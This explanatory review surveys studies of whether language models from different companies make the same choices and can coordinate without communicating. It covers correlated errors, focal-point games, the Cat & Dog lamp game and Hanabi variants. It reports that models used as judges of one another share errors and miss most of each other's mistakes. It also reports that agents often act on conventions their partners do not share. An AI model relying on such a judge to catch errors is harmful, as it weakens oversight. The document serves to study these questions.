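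Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at successive stages of post-training. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.164 after training on rewards for verifiably correct results. The answers' headings and their opening and closing phrases became less alike over the same stages, though. Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1, so the two models did not share their pretraining. But the Allen Institute for AI post-trained both, so this is weak evidence about models from rival companies that use their own data and raters.

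Post-training may also move models away from the human habits they are supposed to share. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that pretrained models almost always predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions did. In the Qwen family, the difference grew with each generation. Two companies' models could still move away from people in the same direction and remain compatible, but shared human text would no longer fully explain their compatibility.

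### When two models make the same mistake

Multiple-choice tests are closer to the problem agents face, because each model has to pick one option. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of test results. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on many questions just by answering correctly.

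| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing a basic design added another 8. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than sharing a developer. The researchers' statistical model implies that when both are wrong, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. This suggests that better models become more alike even when different companies build them. Some of this agreement may not come from human text. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and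 Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Models can agree more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same collections, allowing for differences in question difficulty. Much of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. But the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models fail a question because they learned the same misconception, the method counts the question as hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, for example, those models hardly seemed related. The results for Helm were inconclusive. On Hugging Face, models still fell into groups that matched their developers and families better than their skills.

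This dispute is about why models agree, but coordination depends on how often they agree. Two agents that pick the same tempting option have matched, whatever made it tempting. Knowing the reason would help predict whether they will match on other choices.

Later studies also found strong agreement between companies' models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found in earlier research on human forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading models from different companies judged which of two answers people would prefer. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same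 company.

Agreement of this kind can be harmful. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and make mistakes independently, both will be wrong in about 0.6% of cases. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, so the second judge will miss roughly 60% of the first one's mistakes. Voting among many models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

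Agents that name folders the same way will find each other's files. But if both assume that every date puts the month before the day, one may write code that misreads European dates and the other may approve it. Models paired because they tend to make the same choices are therefore likely to be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

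## Whether models find the same focal points when told to match

The models in those comparisons had no reason to match one another. An agent that needs to match its partner can look for the answer its partner is most likely to give, rather than just give its usual answer. People match more often when they try to, and several experiments have tested whether language models do too.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

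Aharon and colleagues gave language models the 28 multiple-choice questions that people had answered in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question under three instructions. Under "pick", the model chose an option. Under "guess", it had to predict what another language model would choose. Under "coordinate", it and another language model would score only if they chose the same option. The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options.

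They scored the answers with a normalised version of the coordination index. If n answers include m(j) choices of option j, then

coordination index = the sum over all options of m(j) × (m(j) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

normalised index = number of options × coordination index

If ten answers to a question with five options split 6, 2 and 2, the coordination index is (30 + 2 + 2) / 90, or 0.38. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 1.9. Random choice gives a normalised index of 1 on average, for any number of options. The maximum equals the number of options and occurs when everyone chooses the same option.

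The table gives average scores for people, for three versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, and for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
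| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

On a question with five options, a score of 2.18 means two people match about 44% of the time. The models agreed far more than people did when merely picking, but people gained much more from trying to match. Going from "pick" to "coordinate" raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but raised the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29, so most of the models' agreement was already present when they were merely picking.

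Each model column combines versions from a single family, so these scores are weak evidence about agents from different companies. The main comparison also included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B and pooled all seven models. The pool still agreed more than people when picking. When trying to match, it did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Models from one family coordinated better than the pool because their answers varied less. Aharon and colleagues also tested other models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but concentrated on open ones, whose full reasoning they could read.

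### Matching on answers that people would not give

One Nottingham question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option was listed first. When the researchers added a recommendation to choose an option entirely different from the others, the models switched to Ontario, the only option in Canada. Their "coordinate" score was then 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. Yet a person and a model would usually have failed to match, because the person would have chosen Florida and the model Ontario.

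Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. When the options were prizes, people overwhelmingly chose "win money", while the models most often chose "win chocolate". On the prize question, people scored 1.46 when picking and 4.33 when coordinating. The models scored 2.80 when picking and 2.71 when coordinating, so trying to match did not help them.

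Conventions learned from human writing do not easily explain why models choose 1979. Two models can each work out that 1979 is prime, so they may match because both can do the calculation and tend to use it, as few people do.

Aharon and colleagues also mixed answers from people with answers from gpt-oss-120B. In the "coordinate" condition, the mixed group scored lower than people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The mixed group includes pairs of two people and pairs of two copies of the model, so the drop for pairs of a person and a model was presumably larger.

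### A prompt that helped and reasoning that did not

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first recommended choosing an option unlike the rest. The second described four properties that can make an option stand out, such as being the largest or the most central, and told the model to favour options with them. Neither made much difference to the results pooled across models. The third told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam for the other questions), that its partner was a person from the same city, and that it should choose what they would both like.

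This cultural prompt raised the pooled models' scores to at least the human level on both sets of questions. When the options were five times of the week, such as Monday morning and Sunday night, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74 out of 5. People also mostly chose Saturday night when trying to match.

However, the prompt gave both players the same home city and the same idea of their partner. Agents whose developers write their instructions separately would not have this help. The prompt also made the models agree more when they were only picking. Qwen's "pick" score in Amsterdam rose from 1.77 to 2.98, which suggests that the prompt narrowed the range of answers rather than making the models better at predicting a partner's choice.

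Raising reasoning effort from low to medium or high did not clearly improve coordination for either gpt-oss model, and sometimes made it worse. Long chains of reasoning from gpt-oss-120B often ended with the choice of the first option in the list, which doesn't help two players match when they see the list in different orders. With the cultural prompt and high effort, the model often chose 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year, while a partner who stopped reasoning sooner would have chosen 2000. Longer reasoning produces more grounds for choosing, and two players may settle on different ones.

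### Dividing discs on a board

In the Bargaining Table game, the players' interests partly conflict. Each player has a home square on a 9 × 9 board that also holds discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to themselves or the other player. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value and the other gets nothing. If they disagree, each loses 20% of its value.

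There are 2⁵ = 32 ways for the players to agree on all five discs, and neither player can gain by changing an assignment alone in any of them. The natural focal point is to give each disc to the player whose square is closer.

Aharon and colleagues paired the models' assignments with those of 93 university students from an earlier study. Over ten games, two people together earned about 51 points, while gpt-oss-120B and a person earned about 61. When one player in each pair always gave discs to the closer square, the total was 66 or 76, depending on which side that player took. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost 42. The smaller gpt-oss-20B did worse than gpt-oss-120B, and more reasoning effort again did not help.

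So a model can coordinate with people better than people do with one another, at least when the game contains a clear cue. Both players can work out from the description which square is closer, but they need more background knowledge to see why somebody in Nottingham would say Florida.

### Five companies' models on 75 prompts

In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ihle (2025) tested five models from different companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. Each received 75 short prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, up to 4 points per prompt. Average scores ranged from 1.64 for Gemini to 1.84 for GPT-5.

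The five models' scores total 644 points. A match gives one point to each model in the pair, so 322 pairs matched. Five models form ten pairs per prompt, or 750 in all, so the match rate was 43%.

| Prompt | Answers |
|---|---|
| A number between 1 and 10 | All five said "7" |
| A minor lake | All five said "pond" |
| A minor town in the USA | Four said "Springfield" |
| An unusual phrase | Four gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a linguist's example of grammatical nonsense |
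| The worst country | Four said "North Korea" and Claude said "None" |
| An animal | "Dog" and "cat", except that Grok said "llama" |
| A rich man | Five different answers |

Springfield is a common name for American towns and the setting of *The Simpsons*, so the models probably learned it from human writing. Ihle had expected full agreement on "An island", "A moon" and "An AI model" but did not get it. For "An AI model", Grok answered "Grok", and if every model named itself, none would match.

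Ihle wrote the prompts quickly and thought that choosing them more carefully might give more interesting results, so the 43% describes only this list. Requiring an exact match also penalised small differences. DeepSeek and Grok both tried to reproduce the same joke of more than 400 characters and narrowly failed to match. One reader suspected from the answers to "A rich man" that the models had misunderstood the task, but Ihle had read some of their reasoning and thought they understood it. Nobody gave the same prompts to people, although Ihle guessed that the models would beat people who answered quickly.

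### The order of the options

Models that choose the first option in a list will match whenever their lists are in the same order. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models depend on this. The benchmark contains 1,535 scenarios that GPT-5.1 generated from a catalogue of AI risks. In 180 of them, two parties must match on one of two equally good options without communicating. In one, two hospitals have to adopt the same data standard, Alpha or Beta.

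When the scenarios included explicit payoffs, pairs of copies of the same model succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points, though the size of the drop varied widely between models.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 87% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 91% | 87% |
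| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 82% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% | 75% |
| Qwen3 30B | 88% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 52% |

GPT-4o did hardly better than chance once the order of the options no longer helped. If the two players' lists were shuffled separately, a pair that always chose the first option would match half the time instead of every time. A drop of 10.5 points would then mean that position alone decided about a fifth of the scenarios.

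Claude 4.5 Sonnet's written reasoning about the two hospitals shows why some models lose less from shuffling. The model chose Alpha because the scenario mentioned Alpha first and because Alpha comes first in the alphabet. Shuffling removes only the first reason.

Removing the story made matching even easier. When Cobben and colleagues gave the models only the payoffs and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", GPT-5.2 rose from 81% in the original stories to 99%, and Grok 4.1 Fast from 88% to 99%. Presumably both players chose A, since almost nothing but the labels distinguished the options. A realistic story contains many details, and each could be a reason to choose either option.

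Cobben and colleagues also calculated how mixed-model pairs would have done by combining answers the models had already given. On the stories without explicit payoffs, same-model pairs succeeded about 80% of the time. Mixed pairs succeeded 7.5 percentage points less often on average, which is still well above chance. But this result relied on both players reading the options in a fixed order, which two agents working from their own notes may not do.

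### Shared preferences or reasoning about the partner

A reader of Ihle's post objected that the models' answers match because the models learned similar preferences, not because they reason about each other, and that each model would have given the same answer anyway. Ihle replied that the models' reasoning shows them trying to match. For "An island", Claude described the task in its reasoning as a coordination game and looked for a "Schelling point answer", a term that was not in the prompt.

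Claude's reply shows that it understood the task, but not that its reasoning improved the result. "An island" was one of the prompts on which the five models failed to agree. Measuring the effect of trying to match requires asking the same question without any reward for matching, and Ihle acknowledged that the test did not include this comparison.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, made this comparison with 16 models and 301 people. The 12 requests were open-ended, such as naming a city or a colour, so the order of a list could not affect the answers. Some people only had to give a valid answer, others earned a bonus for matching another person, and the rest earned a bonus for giving a different answer. The models answered each request 50 times under each equivalent instruction, with another language model as the partner. The table shows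 how often two answers agreed.

| Pair | Simply pick | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Mixed-model pair | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Same-model pair | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Mixed-model pairs agreed 37% of the time when picking without trying to match, which is more often than people did when they were paid to match. The pairs agreed 16 points more often when trying to match and 28 points less often when trying to differ, so shared preferences don't explain everything. But pairs that agreed more when picking also tended to agree more when trying to match. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and shared preferences account for the larger part of the models' success.

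The answers changed too. Asked for a positive number, the models answered "1" in 5.8% of cases when picking and in 78.8% when trying to match. Asked for a letter, they answered "E" about half the time when trying to match, although it was their fifth most common choice when picking. E is the most frequent letter in English text, so it is easy to single out.

Individual models responded very differently to the instructions. A DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters went from 37% agreement with its own copies when picking to 74% when trying to match. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 89% to 79%, perhaps because looking for a better answer led its copies away from one they already shared. The instructions had practically no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which agreed with itself 92% of the time both when picking and when trying to match, and 93% when trying to differ.

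Reasoning traces were a poor guide to how much a model's choices had changed. Ballestero and colleagues had another language model classify the traces. The share that discussed which answer would stand out to both players, or similar ideas, was 68 points higher when models were trying to match than when they were picking, but agreement between copies rose by only 14 points.

A model may change its answer when told to match without considering its partner. Human writing about coordination games often recommends an obvious choice, so models may also share a learned habit of saying 1 whenever a prompt mentions matching. Ballestero and colleagues tested whether the partner's identity mattered by telling models that they were playing with an identical copy or with another person. Neither message significantly changed agreement when models were trying to match. However, the same answer may have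 been best with any of these partners, in which case even a model that reasoned carefully about its partner would not have changed its choice.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* avoids this difficulty by making the right answer depend on what each player knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model a profession each and asked them to choose the same word from a list of four. One word suited the first player's profession, one the second's, one was loosely related to both, and one was a common word unrelated to either.

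- If both players know both professions, they should choose the word related to both.
- If only the first player knows the other's profession, they should choose the second player's word, because the second player cannot identify any word connected with the first.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose the unrelated word.

A model with a fixed idea of which word stands out will fail in at least some of these conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models did so in only about 20% to 30% of games when just one player knew the other's profession. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed, and even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. Players often chose the word for their own profession, as if their partner could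 see it. In their reasoning, they often confused what they knew with what both players knew.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had also generated the scenarios, which may have made the intended words easier for it to find. There were only ten scenarios, and the other models were a lighter Gemini and open models with up to 31 billion parameters. In this test, one strong model could reason about a partner, while weaker ones had difficulty. Each model played only with itself, so the results do not show how well strong models from different companies would do together.

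The same limit applies to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which told models that they were playing with a copy of themselves. In most two-player games, the copies scored above the standard game-theoretic baseline, especially when they had to choose the same action, but most models scored below it in team games with three possible actions. Model size did not predict success. Hayler and colleagues, who tested language-model agents in very simple coordination games, also blame poor reasoning about the partner for many failures.

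To separate shared preferences from reasoning about a partner, an experiment would have to combine features that these tests have only separately. It would pair models from different companies, shuffle any list for each player, and ask every question both with and without a reward for matching. It would also vary what one player knows about the other, so that the best answer changes while the question stays the same. For example, researchers could tell each of two coding agents that the other can open only one of the project's folders, then ask where to put a shared file. Agents that match only out of habit would keep choosing the usual folder, even when their partner cannot open it.

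## Choices where no convention exists and a mismatch is costly

In most matching games, players who choose differently score nothing, so they lose little by guessing. Agents at work often have a safer option than guessing, such as checking a file or asking for confirmation, but it takes time or money. Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models choose the safer option when human writing contains no single convention for them to follow.

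### The lamp and the wall

Their main test is Cat & Dog, a game that Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Off-Belief Learning*. Alice sees a randomly chosen animal, either a cat or a dog. A wall hides it from Bob, who has to guess which it is. The two players share all gains and losses.

| Player | Action | Effect on the shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Turn on a lamp on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
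| Alice | Remove the wall | −5 |
| Alice | End the game | +1 |
| Bob | Guess the right animal | +10 |
| Bob | Guess the wrong animal | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | +0.5 |

If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and names it, and the pair gets −5 + 10 = 5. Using the lamp is free, and a pair with an agreed code would get 10 every time. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, and the players cannot discuss them. Suppose Bob always guesses, and reads the lamp as Alice meant it with probability p. Then

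value of using the lamp = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

The average payoff from using the lamp reaches 5 only when p, the probability that Bob reads it correctly, is at least 0.75. If he is as likely to misread the lamp as to read it correctly, the average payoff is zero.

The same reasoning applies whenever an agent can either rely on a convention or play safe. If a match gains G, a mismatch loses L and the safe option gains S, the convention is worth using only if

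p ≥ (S + L) / (G + L)

For the lamp, this is 15/20. Deciding whether to delete a partner's "tmp" folder is the same problem with S = 0 and G = 1.

Bob's threshold is much lower. Once Alice has used the lamp, his safe option is worth only 0.5, so he should guess if he is more than 52.5% sure of his reading. Alice therefore can't rely on him to decline when he is in doubt.

A threshold of 0.75 is hard to meet. In the coordination scenarios that Cobben and colleagues tested, shuffling the order of the two options cut the match rate from 85% to about 74.5%. At that rate, using the lamp would be worth 4.9, slightly less than removing the wall. A lamp also gives agents fewer clues than named options in a story do.

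*Off-Belief Learning* leads agents to the safe option by training them to treat a partner's earlier moves as if the partner had made them at random. Bob then learns nothing from the lamp, so he declines to guess, and Alice does better by removing the wall. Separate training runs should all arrive at this policy, because it doesn't rely on an arbitrary code.

### Opposite readings of the same lamp

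Hayler and colleagues first had models play one move at a time. They told each agent in the prompt that it would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them. Different models playing together still scored well below 5.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini recognised that neither code was better and that removing the wall would guarantee 5. It then reasoned that turning on the lamp usually goes with the first option, which was the cat, and used the lamp to try for 10. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a lit lamp naturally meant "dog" because it resembled a warning, and did not consider declining to guess.

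Gemini 3 Pro used the same code every time, so it did well with its own copies. Other models did not manage this. When asked 100 times for Alice's move, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the lamp on regardless of which animal they saw. A lamp that is always on carries no information, so Bob can only guess at random. Grok averaged −0.75 over 100 games with itself, and 53% of those games ended with a score of zero or less. GPT-5.2, which removed the wall about three quarters of the time, averaged 4.50 with itself. Shared training did not give even two copies of Grok a common code. Each copy presumably treated the lamp as a signal for the animal it had just seen, without accounting for what it would have done if it had seen the other one. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy did not help.

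A later round with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, with five games per pairing, gave similar results. The twelve mixed pairings averaged 2.9, and the nine in which Gemini 3.1 Pro did not play Alice averaged 2.2. When it did play Alice, it scored exactly 5 with every partner, as an Alice who always removes the wall would. A careful Alice was thus enough to protect the pair, whatever her partner believed about lamps.

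### When agents write their strategy as a program

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs that play the whole game, as an agent might when writing control code for a robot. Each model wrote six programs, each containing a strategy for Alice and one for Bob, so the two halves can share code. The table gives average scores when Alice's half plays with Bob's half from the same program, from another program by the same model, and from a program by another company's model.

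| Model | Same program | Another program by the same model | Another company's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

About half the games between different companies' programs ended at zero or below, as they would if each company had picked its code by tossing a coin. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistent with themselves but did worst with the others, so consistency alone did not help them coordinate with other companies' models. The same-model column is less certain because it rests on only three pairs of programs per model.

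The models usually tried to derive their codes from an order that any partner could work out, but they used different orders. One common rule put cat before dog and on before off, which makes a lit lamp mean "cat". This rule orders the animals alphabetically but follows the usual phrase "on/off" for the lamp, although "off" comes first in the alphabet. Other programs treated off and on as the binary digits 0 and 1, which puts off first and makes a lit lamp mean "dog". Human writing contains both orders, and the models could not tell which one their partner would use.

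Alphabetical rules also depend on language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent that reads the game in German and applies the first rule will use a lit lamp for "dog", but an agent reading the same game in English will take the lamp to mean "cat". Two shopping agents could run into this problem on a website that serves pages in different languages.

Translation also affected the agents that played one move at a time, even though it left the payoffs unchanged. In English, Qwen3-14B had nearly always removed the wall when it played Alice. When Hayler and colleagues replaced lamp on and lamp off with a red and a blue light, it more often ended the game for 1 point, and it did so even more often when they translated the game into German. The GPT models became more likely to remove the wall when the lights were red and blue.

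The models' orderings conflicted again in a ten-round version, where Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob whether the blue or the red lever is correct. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in which the prompt listed the options, so its square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted both lists alphabetically, so its circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 used the square to mean "the same lever as last time". Across the models, programs paired with themselves averaged 96 out of 100, but programs from different companies averaged 25, less than the 50 they would have earned by removing the wall in every round.

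Agents can also fail to coordinate on who goes first. In another game, two players at opposite ends of a tunnel have to swap places, but only one can pass through the narrow middle at a time. A program written by Claude Opus 4.5 made the player moving right wait, while one written by GPT-5.2 let that player go first. If Claude's player moves right and GPT-5.2's moves left, each waits for the other. With the sides swapped, both try to enter at once and block each other. Hayler and colleagues based the game on a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other. Both cars belonged to the same company, which shows that identical habits do not help when the players need to do different things.

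### Where an inherited order helped

The programs did much better in a small card game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Two players each hold card 1 or card 2 and cannot see the other's card. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees this choice before choosing. B earns 8 points as long as the second player responds sensibly. The first player can instead use A and C to show which card they hold, which earns 10 if the second player understands the code. As with the lamp, two codes are equally good: A for 1 and C for 2, or the reverse.

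Programs from different companies averaged 9.5, and only 3% of their games failed. The models separately arrived at A for 1 and C for 2. If a misunderstanding earned nothing, the second player would have to read the code correctly at least 80% of the time for the code to beat the safe 8 points, so the threshold is probably even higher than in Cat & Dog. The models were right to use a code because letters and numbers each have one well-known order. Agents trained with conventional methods, which cannot use what the labels mean, take the safe 8 points. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, since a convention that people often write down gave independent agents a better result than caution would have.

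Playing one move at a time was less reliable, and Hayler and colleagues do not explain why. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each failed in about a fifth of games against themselves.

The move-by-move agents did well in Hint-Guess, a game in which two players hold cards that each have a number and a letter, such as 1B. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows a card of their own as a hint. An identical card is the obvious hint. If there is none, the player may be able to show a card with the same number or letter, or one that the partner can match to the target by ruling out the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast played in every combination. In the three simpler kinds of game, they always gave the hint a person would give, and their partners always found the target. In games that combined these ways of hinting, they gave the hint a person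 would give 94% of the time, and their partners found the target 92% of the time.

Agents occasionally failed because they overcomplicated the game. In one game, Grok hinted 1B because the target was 1B. GPT-5.4 held that card but guessed 1A, because it assumed a more elaborate code in which 1B stood for one of the cards left over. Programs did much worse at Hint-Guess than agents choosing each move, because they sorted the cards and matched them by position, and other programs did this differently.

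Human conventions can also mislead an agent whose partner ignores them. In a reduced version of Hanabi, Gemini 3 Pro hinted that two of GPT-5.2's cards were 1s to signal that one of them was ready to play, but the other was a useless duplicate. Experienced players follow a rule that hints should only point to cards that will eventually be played. GPT-5.2 relied on this rule, played the duplicate and lost the game with a score of 0. Both models had probably read about the rule in training, but only GPT-5.2 acted on it.

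An agent can also understand some signals without any convention. In the trampoline game, Bob controls a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline beneath Alice, and only Alice knows which. If she jumps, Bob can infer that it is the trampoline, because no sensible partner would jump onto a tiger. Programs from a range of models found this solution, while standard training methods often produce agents that never jump and never pull the lever.

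### When two cues compete

In the original Tiny Hanabi, the payoffs determine a single best code, which uses A for 2 and C for 1, the reverse of the order the models prefer. GPT-5.2 worked out this code from the payoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 used A for 1 and B for 2, which it called natural and which would earn 9 on average if its partner used it too. Programs from different companies averaged only 6.5 and failed in 31% of games, so the familiar order hurt performance here. Methods that ignore the meaning of labels avoid this problem.

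Hayler and colleagues isolated this problem with a new lever game. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another has a big red arrow pointing at it. Both cues are easy to see, so an agent has to guess which one its partner will follow. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the best-paying option in this game and a similar one with codes. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs.

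Either choice is reasonable, but an extra hundredth of a point is trivial compared with the loss from a mismatch, so an agent should choose the lever its partner is more likely to choose. People have similar trouble when payoffs compete with labels, as in the games where a ten-cent difference disrupted a good focal point. The original lever game was easier because only the 0.9 lever stood out.

The second game has rows A to D and columns 1 to 4. Alice knows which column is active and chooses a row, and Bob then chooses a column. Matching the letters with the numbers in their usual order scores 1, while a scrambled code scores 1.01. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the usual order in three of its six programs and the scrambled code in the other three. An agent that is unsure whether the usual order or the higher score matters more can therefore be incompatible even with itself.

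### Stronger models and more reasoning

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better at noticing that the lamp has no agreed meaning, though in principle they should be. In the first tests, the small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the safe policy, removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from the lamp as Bob. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with around a trillion parameters, played much worse than Qwen3-14B.

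More reasoning did not help the smaller models. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 with low reasoning effort, 1.0 with medium and 0.9 with high. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 1.2, −0.75 and 0.4, differences too small to show a trend over 100 games each. Hayler and colleagues read the reasoning and found that longer thinking made these models more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume their partner would follow it.

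For three newer models, more effort did lead to more caution. The table shows how often each removed the wall when playing Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

In nearly all other cases, they used the lamp. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that a model may recognise the problem only after thinking for some time. This matters because a developer may run agents at low effort to save money. It also makes model names a poor guide to compatibility, since two agents running Opus 5 at different settings could make opposite choices.

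### How the size of the stakes changes choices

An agent might use the lamp too often because it likes risk or because it overestimates the chance that its partner will understand. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested models' attitudes to risk by offering them a choice between a certain amount of money and an even chance of a lower or a higher amount. For gambles worth $10 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, meaning it chose whichever option had the higher average value. Its frequent use of the lamp therefore looks more like overconfidence about its partner than a liking for risk, although the lamp game uses points instead of dollars and requires the model to estimate the odds.

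Mikaelson and colleagues then raised the average value of the gamble from $10 to $10 million. All four leading models tested became more cautious: they would take a smaller guaranteed sum, relative to the gamble's average value, instead of gambling. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed almost risk-neutral throughout. The researchers suggest that the leading models may have learned human caution about large sums from their training data, or that post-training made them more careful when more was at stake.

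A cautious agent should need more than a 75% chance of being understood before it uses the lamp. As a rough illustration, suppose it marks down any gamble by k times its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the outcomes vary. The lamp is then worth

20p − 10 − k × 20 × √(p(1 − p))

The money gambles paid either half or one and a half times their average value, so an agent that values them at 5% below that average has a k of 0.1. The table gives k for each measured discount, calculated the same way.

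| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Chance needed at $10 | Chance needed at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 75% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 79% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 79% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 83% | 90% |

These thresholds are approximate because the money gambles involved no losses and all offered even odds. They suggest that two agents with the same estimate of their partner could make different choices. With an estimate of 80%, GPT-5.6 Sol should use the lamp when the stakes are small, while Claude Sonnet 5 should remove the wall. When the stakes are very large, all four should remove the wall, so caution could make agents more compatible where a safe option exists.

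Higher stakes affect models differently, however. In a betting game in which every player started with 1,000 chips, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) raised the cost of entering each hand. Models generally took fewer risks, but some became more cautious overall while others kept playing, only less aggressively.

Models can also respond to the size of the numbers when it should not matter. Multiplying every payoff in Cat & Dog by 1,000 leaves the threshold at 0.75, because every term in the formula grows by the same factor. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether models ignore such a change in a different game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Players receive penalties of 2 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player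 gets 0 and the other gets 10. Each player therefore does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and had each of five models play against itself in five languages. Every model's cooperation rate changed.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
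|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

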